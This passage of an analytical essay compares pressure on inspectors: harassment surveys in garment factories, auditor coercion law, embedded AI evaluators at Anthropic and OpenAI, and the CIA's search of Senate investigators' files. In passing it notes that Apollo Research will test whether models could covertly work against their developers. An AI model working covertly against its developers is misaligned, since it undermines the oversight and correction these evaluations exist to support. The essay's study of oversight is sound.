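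Survey researchers have used a related technique, randomised response, since the statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965. The respondent rolls a die in private, says "yes" if it lands on certain numbers, and otherwise tells the truth. But a frightened respondent can ignore the die and say "no", and if everyone does that, a "yes" is incriminating again. In what economists call hard garbling, the system changes the answers itself, so the method doesn't depend on the respondent's cooperation.

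*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2019) compared hard garbling, randomised response and direct questions in laboratory experiments. Hard garbling drew out more information than direct questions, as the theory predicts. Randomised response did much better than predicted, but behaviour moved towards the theory once participants could learn from one another's results. False accusations caused a small but persistent error in the estimates.

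### Harassment in Bangladeshi garment factories

The first test outside a laboratory was at a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed workers at two of the company's plants about their line supervisors. The workers were in effect inspecting their supervisors for senior management, which had asked for the research. About 81% of the workers in the sample were women, and more than 90% of managers were men.

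Workers there had reason to be careful. VoxDev, a website on development economics, cites research in which people who reported violence by a co-worker suffered large falls in employment and earnings that lasted at least five years. Some of that loss may come from the violence itself, but workers deciding whether to report would still find it hard to ignore.

Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours, when they could talk in private. They asked workers whether their supervisor had threatened them or harassed them physically or sexually in the past year. For each question, the interviewer read out a list of acts, and the worker answered "yes" if any had happened, without saying which. The researchers chose at random whose answers to garble, and the other workers answered directly. When garbling answers, the system kept every "yes" and changed 20% of the "no" answers to "yes".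 Interviewers explained this beforehand and told workers who might complain that "you won't be the only one saying YES".

One interviewer had not followed the procedure for entering answers, so the researchers dropped her 101 interviews. They also dropped one interview with a worker under 18. The results come from the remaining 2,143.

| Harassment by the supervisor | Share reporting it when asked directly | Increase with garbling | Relative increase |
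|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | 4.5 percentage points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 percentage points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 percentage points | 271% |

These figures exclude the false complaints that the system added. The researchers knew the rate of garbling, so they could correct for it. The share of workers who meant to say "yes" is the recorded share minus 0.2, divided by 0.8. Pooling all the garbled interviews, they estimated that 7.7% of workers meant to report sexual harassment. At that rate the system records a complaint for about 26% of workers, and fewer than three in ten of those complaints are genuine, so a supervisor who got hold of the list would learn little about any one person on it. Boudreau and colleagues calculate from the direct interviews that the company's own complaint channels would have picked up the sexual harassment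 of about 1.9% of workers.

Garbling raised men's reports of threats by 12 percentage points and women's by about 3. The effect on reports of sexual harassment also looked larger among men, but the sample contained too few men to be sure. To reassure workers, the researchers also began some interviews by chatting about family and hobbies, and in others they didn't ask which team the worker belonged to. Neither approach clearly increased reporting.

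Workers seem to have been responding to the garbling itself, not just to the script's assurance that it was safe to report a problem. Boudreau and colleagues checked this with another sensitive question, about supervisors who obstructed requests for leave, which everybody answered directly. Workers who had just had the garbling explained to them were no more likely to complain, as one would expect if they trusted the garbling rather than the researchers in general. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result either. About 9% of workers in the garbled group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but when the researchers counted all of those workers' answers as "no", reports still rose by between 3.6 and 3.8 points for each kind of harassment.

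False accusations are harder to rule out. The estimates assume there were none, which is plausible given the stigma of reporting and how few workers complained when asked directly. The effects were also not consistently larger among workers with enough schooling for promotion, who might have lied to damage a supervisor and take his job. The bigger limitation is that complaints had almost no consequences. Senior managers saw only totals, and no supervisor was investigated because of a worker's answer. The experiment therefore shows that garbling gets people to complain, which is the first of the two steps in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice. It didn't test what happens when complaints lead to action, which gives supervisors a reason to retaliate and malicious workers a reason to lie.

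In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (2025), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues report that they have since reproduced the main result in a community survey and a pilot experiment. They also describe the design of a larger trial with 5,377 workers, which compares garbling rates of 1% and 20% and gives the direct and garbled groups reassurances as similar as possible. If workers understand how garbling protects them, the higher rate should produce more reports, though any deniability may be enough for some. The trial also asks workers about fatal accidents at their factory, so the researchers can check the answers against newspaper reports to see whether garbling encourages false ones.

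The 2023 survey also suggested that victims were isolated. In 40% of teams, at least one of the workers surveyed had suffered sexual harassment and was willing to say so, but only 8% of those teams had a second. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a company which waits for two accusers before it acts would miss most cases. The 8% figure probably overstates the isolation, because it rests on about seven workers per team, while the average team had 53 members, and 7.7% of 53 is about four people. There may often have been a second victim whom the surveyors did not call. She would still have had to come forward, however, and a rule that requires several accusers can discourage her from doing so.

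### When heavier punishment weakens accusations

*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows how this can happen when the penalty for the accused is severe. In its model, a boss can abuse any of several subordinates, each of whom knows only what he did to her. A judge convicts him if the accusations make it likely enough that he has abused at least one of them. If the judge acquits, the boss retaliates against whoever accused him. The subordinates would rather tell the truth, but some also have grudges and want him convicted regardless.

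Suppose two women work for the same boss, and a judge will punish him only if both accuse him. A boss who fears the penalty will abuse at most one of them, because abusing both would invite the second accusation. His victim therefore expects the other woman to have nothing to report, so her own accusation will probably fail and bring retaliation. The woman he did not abuse can infer that he is more likely to have abused her colleague, who may be about to accuse him. If she bears a grudge, this makes it relatively safe for her to accuse him falsely. Because victims hold back while people with grudges come forward, an accusation is weaker evidence that the boss is guilty.

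The judge can't fix this by convicting on a single accusation, because so many subordinates hold grudges that one accusation isn't convincing enough. As the penalty grows relative to what the boss gains from abuse, the judge comes to convict only when every subordinate accuses the boss, and even then the accusations provide almost no information. They can bring the judge to the required level of certainty only if the probability of abuse was already close to that level. If the judge required 80% certainty, about 80% of bosses would have to be abusers. With only one subordinate, by contrast, her report becomes reliable and abuse disappears as the penalty rises, because she doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do.

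The result still holds if a few bosses abuse everyone who works for them. Their victims don't know which kind of boss they have, and as long as such bosses are rare, each victim will assume she is probably the only one. Pei and Strulovici suggest that this is how some serial abusers get away with it. It is less likely to explain the isolated victims in Bangladesh, where workers had little legal recourse, so the threat of severe punishment didn't make supervisors cautious.

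The most direct remedy is a lighter penalty. When the penalty is in a middle range, a single accusation is sometimes enough to convict. A boss who has abused one subordinate then has less to lose by abusing another, so a victim has reason to expect support, and accusations become more credible. Fewer bosses abuse anyone, but those who do have more victims. An organisation can also expose fewer subordinates to each boss, since in the model a boss with more subordinates is more likely to abuse at least one of them.

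Alternatively, the judge can assess each alleged crime separately, and convict only if at least one of them is likely enough on its own. Subordinates then gain nothing by coordinating, and abuse can become very rare even under heavy penalties. But the verdicts can look unjust. Suppose the judge requires 50% certainty. One man faces a single accusation that is 60% likely to be true, and another faces two unrelated accusations, each 45% likely. The judge convicts the first and acquits the second, although the second is about 70% likely to have abused someone. A later version of the paper, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), finds that judging the accusations together reduces the largest number of crimes that one person commits, but makes crime more frequent on average.

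Finally, the organisation could compensate a subordinate who is the only accuser for the retaliation she can expect. With large enough penalties, this makes accusations almost as reliable as those of a single witness. But it costs money, and the boss and his subordinates could conspire to collect it. Raising the money by fining those who kept quiet while others spoke up would give each subordinate a new reason to accuse the boss whenever she expected her colleagues to.

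## Company auditors and AI evaluators: pressure from the client

An accounts clerk who reports her manager risks being fired by him. An outside auditor should be harder to punish because she works for a separate firm, but the company she audits pays that firm and can replace it. Outside evaluators of AI models also depend on the companies they examine. Some take no money from them, but even those evaluators can't test an unreleased model or read internal records without the company's permission.

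### What the client can take away

Suppose an accounting firm earns $2 million of its $50 million annual revenue from one manufacturer. The firm could survive losing that 4%, but the partner in charge of the audit may get half her work from this client. If she refuses to approve an inflated valuation and the finance director threatens to take the audit elsewhere, she has much more to lose than her firm does. He can also, at almost no risk to himself, ask the firm to replace her with a more agreeable partner.

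Carl Bass, an accounting expert at the auditor Arthur Andersen, objected to some of the deals made by its client Enron, an energy company. Documents that congressional investigators released in 2002 showed that Enron had complained about him. Andersen took him off Enron's affairs in March 2001, and Enron went bankrupt nine months later.

A client can also sue its auditor, or refuse to give her the records she asks for. Refusing access hinders an AI evaluator more than it hinders an accountant. An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can ask the bank, but only the developer can provide an unreleased model. In this respect evaluators are more like weapons inspectors, whom a government can keep out of the country.

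A client has leverage over its auditor even if it never uses it. An auditor who softens a finding for fear of losing the client, without being threatened, is dependent on the client but has not been coerced. Proving coercion requires showing that the client used the prospect of a loss to change her finding. American securities law mostly addresses coercion, while the accounting profession's ethics code also tries to reduce dependence.

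### The law against coercing auditors

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 303, titled *Improper influence on conduct of audits* in the U.S. Code, bars a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor in order to make the company's financial statements materially misleading.

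The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then wrote a broader version into its Rule 13b2-2. The SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003) requires only that the person knew or should have known that the pressure, if successful, could make the financial statements materially misleading. A prosecutor would not have to prove that the finance director meant to deceive investors. The rule applies even if the auditor does not give in, so it also covers what most philosophers would call attempted coercion.

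The Commission's examples of conduct that could break the rule include cancelling, or threatening to cancel, an audit or consulting contract because the auditor objects to the company's accounting; trying to have the objecting partner removed; blackmail; and physical threats. They also include bribes, such as the offer of a future job, and misleading legal advice.

A company may still change auditors for ordinary reasons, such as a lower fee, and one that wants to punish an auditor can claim such a reason. Two other American rules make this harder. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act gives a committee of independent directors the power to hire and dismiss a listed company's auditor, so the finance director can't do it alone. A company that changes auditors must publicly disclose any recent disagreements with the old one, and the old auditor can say publicly whether that account is accurate.

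Violating Rule 13b2-2 can lead to cease-and-desist orders, injunctions, and civil or criminal penalties, according to the law firm Dorsey (2003). But only the SEC can enforce section 303 in civil proceedings, so an auditor whose client threatens her can't sue under it herself and has to persuade the SEC to act. The SEC later gave similar protection to some inspectors inside companies. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC final rule* describes a ban on coercing the chief compliance officers of firms that deal in security-based swaps, a type of financial contract. The ban applies to every employee of the firm as well as its officers and directors.

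In May 2011 auditors from Deloitte's Chinese firm went to the banks of Longtop Financial Technologies, a Chinese software company listed in New York, to check its cash balances. According to Deloitte's resignation letter, Longtop told the banks that Deloitte was not its auditor and seized documents from the auditors on bank premises. It also threatened to keep Deloitte's staff in its offices unless they left their audit files behind, and then took some of their papers. Deloitte resigned within days, writing that Longtop's chairman had admitted to recording fake revenue and fake cash.

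Deloitte may have lost some of its files because of the threats, but Longtop didn't get a clean audit. The auditors already had good reason to suspect fraud when Longtop threatened them, and intimidation could only make them more suspicious. That November the SEC began proceedings to revoke the registration of Longtop's securities, and it revoked it in December. The SEC argued that the company had failed to file reliable audited accounts, which was easier to prove than intimidation in an office in China. But the revocation hurt shareholders as well as the people who had made the threats.

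### Intimidation in the accountants' code

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, in its *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, asks accountants to act before matters get that far. The code defines an intimidation threat as the risk that actual or perceived pressure, including attempts at undue influence, will deter an accountant from acting objectively. A "threat" in the code is therefore a danger to the accountant's judgement, and can exist even when nobody has threatened her.

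Some of the code's examples are also threats in the ordinary sense. In one, a client threatens to dismiss the accountant over a professional disagreement. In another, a client threatens to reveal that the accountant accepted a large gift from it, using something like a bribe as material for blackmail. The code also counts it as a threat when an accountant feels she must agree with a client because the client knows more about the subject. People who inspect new technology are often in this position.

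An accountant who identifies such a danger must judge how serious it is. If it is too serious to accept, she has to remove its cause, reduce it with safeguards, or refuse or end the work. A typical safeguard is to have someone outside the audit team review the disputed judgements. If the client is suing or threatening to sue, the firm may take the individuals involved off the audit, though that could be what the client wants.

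The code limits how much an audit firm can depend on one client's fees. If a listed company provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees for two years in a row, an outside accountant may have to review the audit. After five such years the firm must normally give up the client. The manufacturer in the example provides only 4%, but one partner depends on it for half her work. The code includes a warning about this kind of dependence too, but sets no percentage, so the firm has to recognise the problem itself.

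### METR's access to Anthropic

Evaluators of AI models don't have comparable rules yet. Their protection depends mostly on the terms they can negotiate with the companies they evaluate.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing this with a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

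METR had previously worked under tighter restrictions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the text.

The October terms removed the veto. METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, although Anthropic decides what falls into them. METR can disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depended on the missing material. This makes it harder for Anthropic to use redaction as a threat, because METR could tell readers that something important was missing.

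The first test of these terms came on November 5, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and the redactions aren't evidence of coercion, but outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

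On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The review agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was evidently free to contradict Anthropic on an important point, though a finding that could stop Anthropic from releasing a model would be a harder test of that freedom.

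Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The terms Anthropic published a month later address part of the criticism by removing the veto. They don't address the point about revocation, because METR is on Anthropic's premises by invitation.

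Anthropic has compared the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. A bank can't remove its examiners when it dislikes their findings, because they have legal authority to be there. If Anthropic removed METR, it would break a public commitment and people would notice, but the damage would be to its reputation. The company gave itself until December 15, 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

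### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research would look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce would examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse models' inner workings.

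These agreements give the assessors less than Altman had promised. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

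OpenAI can see Transluce's report before publication and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might not hear of a serious problem in one of them. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes directly to the committee. The committee's role is a little like that of the directors who oversee a company's auditor, and Transluce can report pressure from managers to it.

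Apollo negotiated terms under which OpenAI may request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency" and describes as an essential part of the pilot. These explanations make interference visible when the evidence itself has to stay secret, roughly as the disclosure of disagreements does for auditors.

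OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before they become public. Delay is sensible if a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but the company also learns what the inspector has found while she can still change her report. Schelling's unerasable traffic tickets avoid this danger. Transluce's arrangement offers partial protection, because the board committee receives the complete findings whatever OpenAI removes from the public report.

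Employees who talk to the assessors are more exposed. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Such an employee would therefore have to let the company know that she wanted to raise a concern, which could expose her to the kind of retaliation that factory workers feared. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm.

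Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list.

OpenAI has less financial leverage over Transluce than it would over an ordinary auditor, because Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot. OpenAI does cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values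 its independence, but the prospect of such a large sale could still make an assessor reluctant to offend the buyer.

The agreements are also short. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. If OpenAI disliked a report, it could let the agreement expire and invite another assessor, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the findings were the reason. The assessors' future work therefore depends on the company, as an audit partner's does on her largest client, though none of this shows that OpenAI has threatened an assessor.

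### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the Act and assess its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

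The law reduces several kinds of leverage that developers have over their auditors. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. Refusing access, which today would at most break a promise, would then be illegal. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, adds that the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which can't depend on the results. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Act also requires screening for conflicts of interest and publication of audit reports. The Act also gives the developer's employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

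Rule 13b2-2 forbids coercion of financial auditors, but none of these provisions forbids a developer to coerce its auditor. Unless another part of the Act does, a developer could hint that next year's contract depends on a favourable report. The ban on fees that depend on results wouldn't clearly prevent this, because the auditor would still receive the full fee for this year's work. The developer also chooses its auditor. Few firms are likely to have the technical expertise the Act requires, which could help auditors because a developer couldn't easily replace them. But there are also few large developers, so each auditor may depend heavily on one or two clients.

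### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Some nonprofit groups scrutinise AI companies without being invited to. A company can't withdraw access it never gave them, but it can involve them in litigation.

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, who accused it of abandoning its nonprofit mission. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure, according to NBC News. That October Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home while he and his wife were having dinner. Among other things, the lawyers demanded his private communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode had supported.

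Calvin accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics and to imply that Musk was behind them. He denied that Musk was involved with Encode, and the group refused to hand over the documents.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had itself entered the dispute by filing a brief supporting Musk's position. OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Kwon described the subpoena as a routine step in litigation and said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

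Kwon's explanation accounts for some of the questions, since a company may reasonably ask who is supporting its opponent in court. It accounts less well for the demand about SB 53, which had no obvious connection to Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the episode did not seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

The public evidence doesn't establish coercion. Calvin did not say that OpenAI had offered to withdraw the subpoena if Encode stopped campaigning, so his account includes no explicit threat of the kind that Longtop's auditors reported. OpenAI may have meant the subpoenas as retaliation for past criticism or as a warning to other critics, but the two sides disagree about its motives.

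If the aim was to silence Calvin, it failed, because he publicised the dispute. The subpoenas could still do harm in other ways. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said that his group could not buy insurance against the legal risks of its work after it was also subpoenaed.

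## The CIA and the Senate committee that investigated it

METR's evaluators work in Anthropic's offices, on Anthropic's equipment. Investigators for the U.S. Senate accepted a similar arrangement in 2009, when they began to study how the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the attacks of September 11, 2001. They worked in a building the CIA leased, on a network it ran. Five years later, the CIA reported them to the Justice Department for possible crimes.

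### The shared network

In December 2007 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some interrogations. The agency's director assured the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees the CIA, that written records described the sessions well enough, and two of the committee's staff members spent months reading them. According to *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report*, a speech to the Senate (Feinstein, 2014), the staff members found treatment far harsher than the CIA had described. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, was the committee's chair when it voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation on March 5, 2009.

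The committee wanted the CIA to send the documents to the Senate, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, then the agency's director, offered instead to let committee staff read them at a secure site in northern Virginia. The CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014) records that the committee had been ready to subpoena unredacted files, and that the agency gave access to avoid a long court fight.

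Feinstein and Panetta set the terms in letters that June, and Feinstein quoted the main ones in a 2014 letter that the CIA (2023) has since released. The committee would have its own walled-off drive on the network, which only the committee and the CIA's technicians could enter unless the committee authorised someone else. But the two sides never signed a final agreement, and the letters didn't cover what would happen if somebody suspected a security breach. Each time the Senate staff logged in, they had to click past a banner warning that the CIA might monitor their use of the system.

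The agency eventually supplied 6.2 million pages, without an index. In February and May 2010, about 920 documents disappeared from the committee's side of the network. Feinstein said that CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The accountability board said that the agency had released the documents by mistake before checking whether the president could withhold them. The CIA apologised, and both it and the White House promised that this would not happen again.

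### The Panetta Review

Panetta had also asked CIA employees to summarise the documents going to the committee. On November 9, 2010, the Senate's lead investigator, Daniel Jones, came across drafts of these summaries, according to VICE News' *The Google Search That Made the CIA Spy on the US Senate*, which draws on files the outlet obtained by suing the agency. Jones was using a Google search tool that the CIA had installed for the committee's staff. The tool had faulty settings and could return files from the CIA's side of the network, so he may have opened documents the agency never meant to release. Officials told VICE News that he didn't know the documents were off limits.

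The drafts became known as the Panetta Review. Feinstein said they acknowledged significant wrongdoing by the CIA. Jones copied them and shared them with four colleagues. Most of the originals later disappeared from the committee's view.

The committee approved its 6,300-page study in December 2012, by 9 votes to 6. When the CIA replied the following June, it disputed important findings that its own employees had accepted in the Panetta Review. Committee staff then took a printed portion of the review to a safe in their Senate offices, after blacking out names and locations themselves. They didn't tell the CIA, because they feared it would destroy the documents or cut off access to them. That November Feinstein formally asked the CIA for a complete copy, and her letter led officials there to suspect that the committee already had one.

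### The search and the referral

The CIA refused the request in early January 2014 and looked for the review on the committee's drive. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) describes how two agency lawyers had technicians use their administrator access to search it. The technicians found the files. The lawyers also asked the agency's monitoring staff to find out what the Senate investigators had done with the files.

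John Brennan, by then the director, ordered a halt on January 14 and the next day told Feinstein and the committee's senior Republican, Saxby Chambliss, about the search. The agency's Office of Security carried on anyway, running a keyword search of all the Democratic staff's emails on the network and reading some of them.

In a letter to Feinstein on January 27, Brennan presented the search as a response to a possible security breach. The agency's log of documents given to the committee didn't include the Panetta Review, which was marked as legally privileged and dated from after the agreed period. The network also held the real names of CIA personnel and the locations of secret prisons, so a leak between its two sides could have been serious. Brennan proposed a joint investigation with the committee's security officer and said he would welcome an independent one.

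Feinstein replied in her speech that the committee's requests had no end date, and that the CIA had supplied thousands of other internal documents, some with similar markings. Above all, she said, the CIA had searched the committee's computers without first asking how the committee's staff had obtained the review.

The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, whose office investigates misconduct within the agency, reported the search to the Justice Department as a possible crime. On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel, Robert Eatinger, sent the department a report suggesting that Senate staff had "exploited a software vulnerability" in violation of computer fraud law. Eatinger had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times.

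Feinstein told the Senate on March 11 that she saw the referral as "a potential effort to intimidate this staff". She did not describe any offer to withdraw the referral if the committee softened its study, so it was not an explicit threat. It could have been retaliation or a warning of what might follow publication. The CIA could answer that an executive order required it to report possible crimes, and the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014) accepts that the order applied. But Buckley found that Eatinger had relied on inaccurate information and that the accusation had no factual basis.

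Whatever its purpose, the referral put Jones in a difficult position. Ackerman (2016) writes in *A constitutional crisis*, a report for The Guardian, that the CIA was demanding that Feinstein fire him, while Republicans on the committee wanted him to testify. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a former federal prosecutor, warned him that if he protected himself by consulting a lawyer or invoking his right to silence, Republicans could use it against the study.

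### Two verdicts on the CIA

The Justice Department announced on July 10 that it had too little evidence to open a criminal investigation of either side, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA-Senate intelligence dispute won't lead to criminal investigation* (2014). A Senate aide told PBS that the CIA employees escaped charges partly because the computers were on an agency network subject to monitoring.

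Buckley finished his own investigation eight days later. He found that the two lawyers and three technicians had improperly accessed the committee's drive, and that the technicians had not been forthcoming when his office first questioned them. The accusation against the Senate staff looked especially weak because a staff member had told the CIA in November 2012 that the search tool was indexing the staff's own work, and had asked it to stop (Buckley's findings, quoted in emptywheel, 2015). The agency corrected the settings in April 2013, nine months before it searched the committee's drive.

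Brennan apologised to Feinstein and Chambliss in person. He had also drafted a written apology conceding that the search was inconsistent with the 2009 understanding, but never sent it. The CIA released the draft to VICE News by mistake and asked the outlet not to publish it.

Brennan then appointed an accountability board led by Evan Bayh, a former Democratic senator. At least three of its five members were CIA officials. The board rejected most of Buckley's findings, called the five employees' conduct reasonable and recommended no discipline. It agreed that the Office of Security should not have read the Senate staff's emails, but said that only five had been read and considered them inconsequential.

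The board's best argument was that the agency had often looked for CIA documents on the committee's side of the network, sometimes at the request of Senate staff. The two sides had also never agreed on how to investigate a suspected breach. But the board's claim that there was no clear agreement on access is hard to reconcile with Panetta's letter of June 4, 2009. The board quotes his statement that CIA staff would need to enter the wider network but omits the words just before it, which made an exception for the committee's drive. Buckley's reading of the letters is more convincing, and Brennan adopted it in an apology he never sent.

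They also disagreed about the basis for the referral. Buckley concluded that it rested entirely on what the two lawyers had told the Office of Security, and that the office's own technical work didn't support it. The board answered that the technical team had supplied the factual basis. Redactions in both documents make it harder to tell who was right. The Justice Department didn't find the evidence strong enough to investigate.

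### Inspecting on the inspectee's network

The CIA had four kinds of leverage over the investigators: it controlled the building, held the evidence, could watch them work and could report them to prosecutors. These reinforced one another. Because documents had already vanished once, the staff made copies and secretly took some of them away, which then helped make them look like thieves. An organisation that controls the evidence in its own inspection can push honest inspectors into actions it can later report as misconduct.

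Monitoring had a similar effect. The CIA's accountability board noted that the agency's systems recorded nearly all activity on the committee's part of the network. The CIA could use those records to learn which documents interested the investigators and to build a case against the investigators themselves. In 2009 the agency had also asked to review all the staff's notes on the interrogation files before the notes left the building, but the committee refused.

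The staff would have needed some of the CIA's equipment to defend themselves. The search tool was the best evidence of how Jones had found the Panetta Review. In an internal email of April 1, 2014, someone warned that the tool had recently been replaced, despite an order to preserve records. The CIA told VICE News that this was a periodic update and that it had kept all the relevant data. That may well be true, but the staff had to rely on the CIA, which had accused them, to preserve their evidence.

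The agency had legitimate reasons to monitor the network. Its records had exposed misconduct by one Senate staff member, who was then taken off the investigation, and an attempt by another to get around a restriction on printing. An outside body could have kept the records and released them only if both sides agreed. Moving the documents to the Senate would have been a stronger safeguard. Feinstein argued that if the CIA had allowed this from the start, it could not have removed any files.

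### Why the committee published anyway

The referral came too late to change most of the committee's findings, because the committee had approved the study fourteen months earlier. Its staff were in much the same position as Schelling's police officer, who has already written the ticket when the driver starts to argue. But they were still revising the text, and the committee still had to get a summary declassified. The White House put the CIA in charge of proposing redactions, and the agency wanted to remove large parts of the summary.

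Senators had the sort of legal immunity that Argentina's central bankers had sought without success. The Speech or Debate Clause of the U.S. Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for their legislative work, including what they say on the Senate floor. Senator Mark Udall used this immunity as leverage during the argument over redactions, when he threatened to read the study into the congressional record. The Supreme Court has extended the clause to aides who do legislative work, but the staff were less secure because a prosecutor could have argued that breaking into a CIA folder did not qualify.

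Membership of a committee also protected the senators. The CIA could frighten Jones, or even get him fired, without changing any votes. But the committee was divided. Its Republicans had withdrawn from the investigation in 2009, and two changed votes in December 2012 would have defeated the study. The search may have united the committee more than the study had. On March 13, two days after Feinstein's speech, all its members voted to send Brennan questions about the search, and Feinstein and Chambliss both signed the letter.

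Feinstein tried for almost two months to resolve the matter privately before she spoke. Her speech turned a secret accusation against a few employees into a public dispute between Congress and the CIA. The Senate majority leader, Harry Reid, called the hacking charge "patently absurd" in a letter to Brennan and ordered a forensic examination of the committee's computers. Eatinger told the accountability board that he withdrew from matters concerning the interrogation programme after the speech, though Buckley believed he had done so earlier. This fits Schelling's observation that some threats cannot withstand publicity, since the accusation looks much worse once people know that it came from a man whom the study names 1,600 times.

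Publicity worked partly because of Feinstein's position. She chaired the committee, her party controlled the Senate, and the White House had said it supported releasing the findings. An accounts clerk who accused her manager of intimidation would have none of these advantages.

The speech also did little to punish the CIA. Brennan didn't answer the committee's questions until the accountability board had issued its report, and then he referred senators to that report. In July 2014 the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2014) was still asking whether the agency believed it could search Senate files again.

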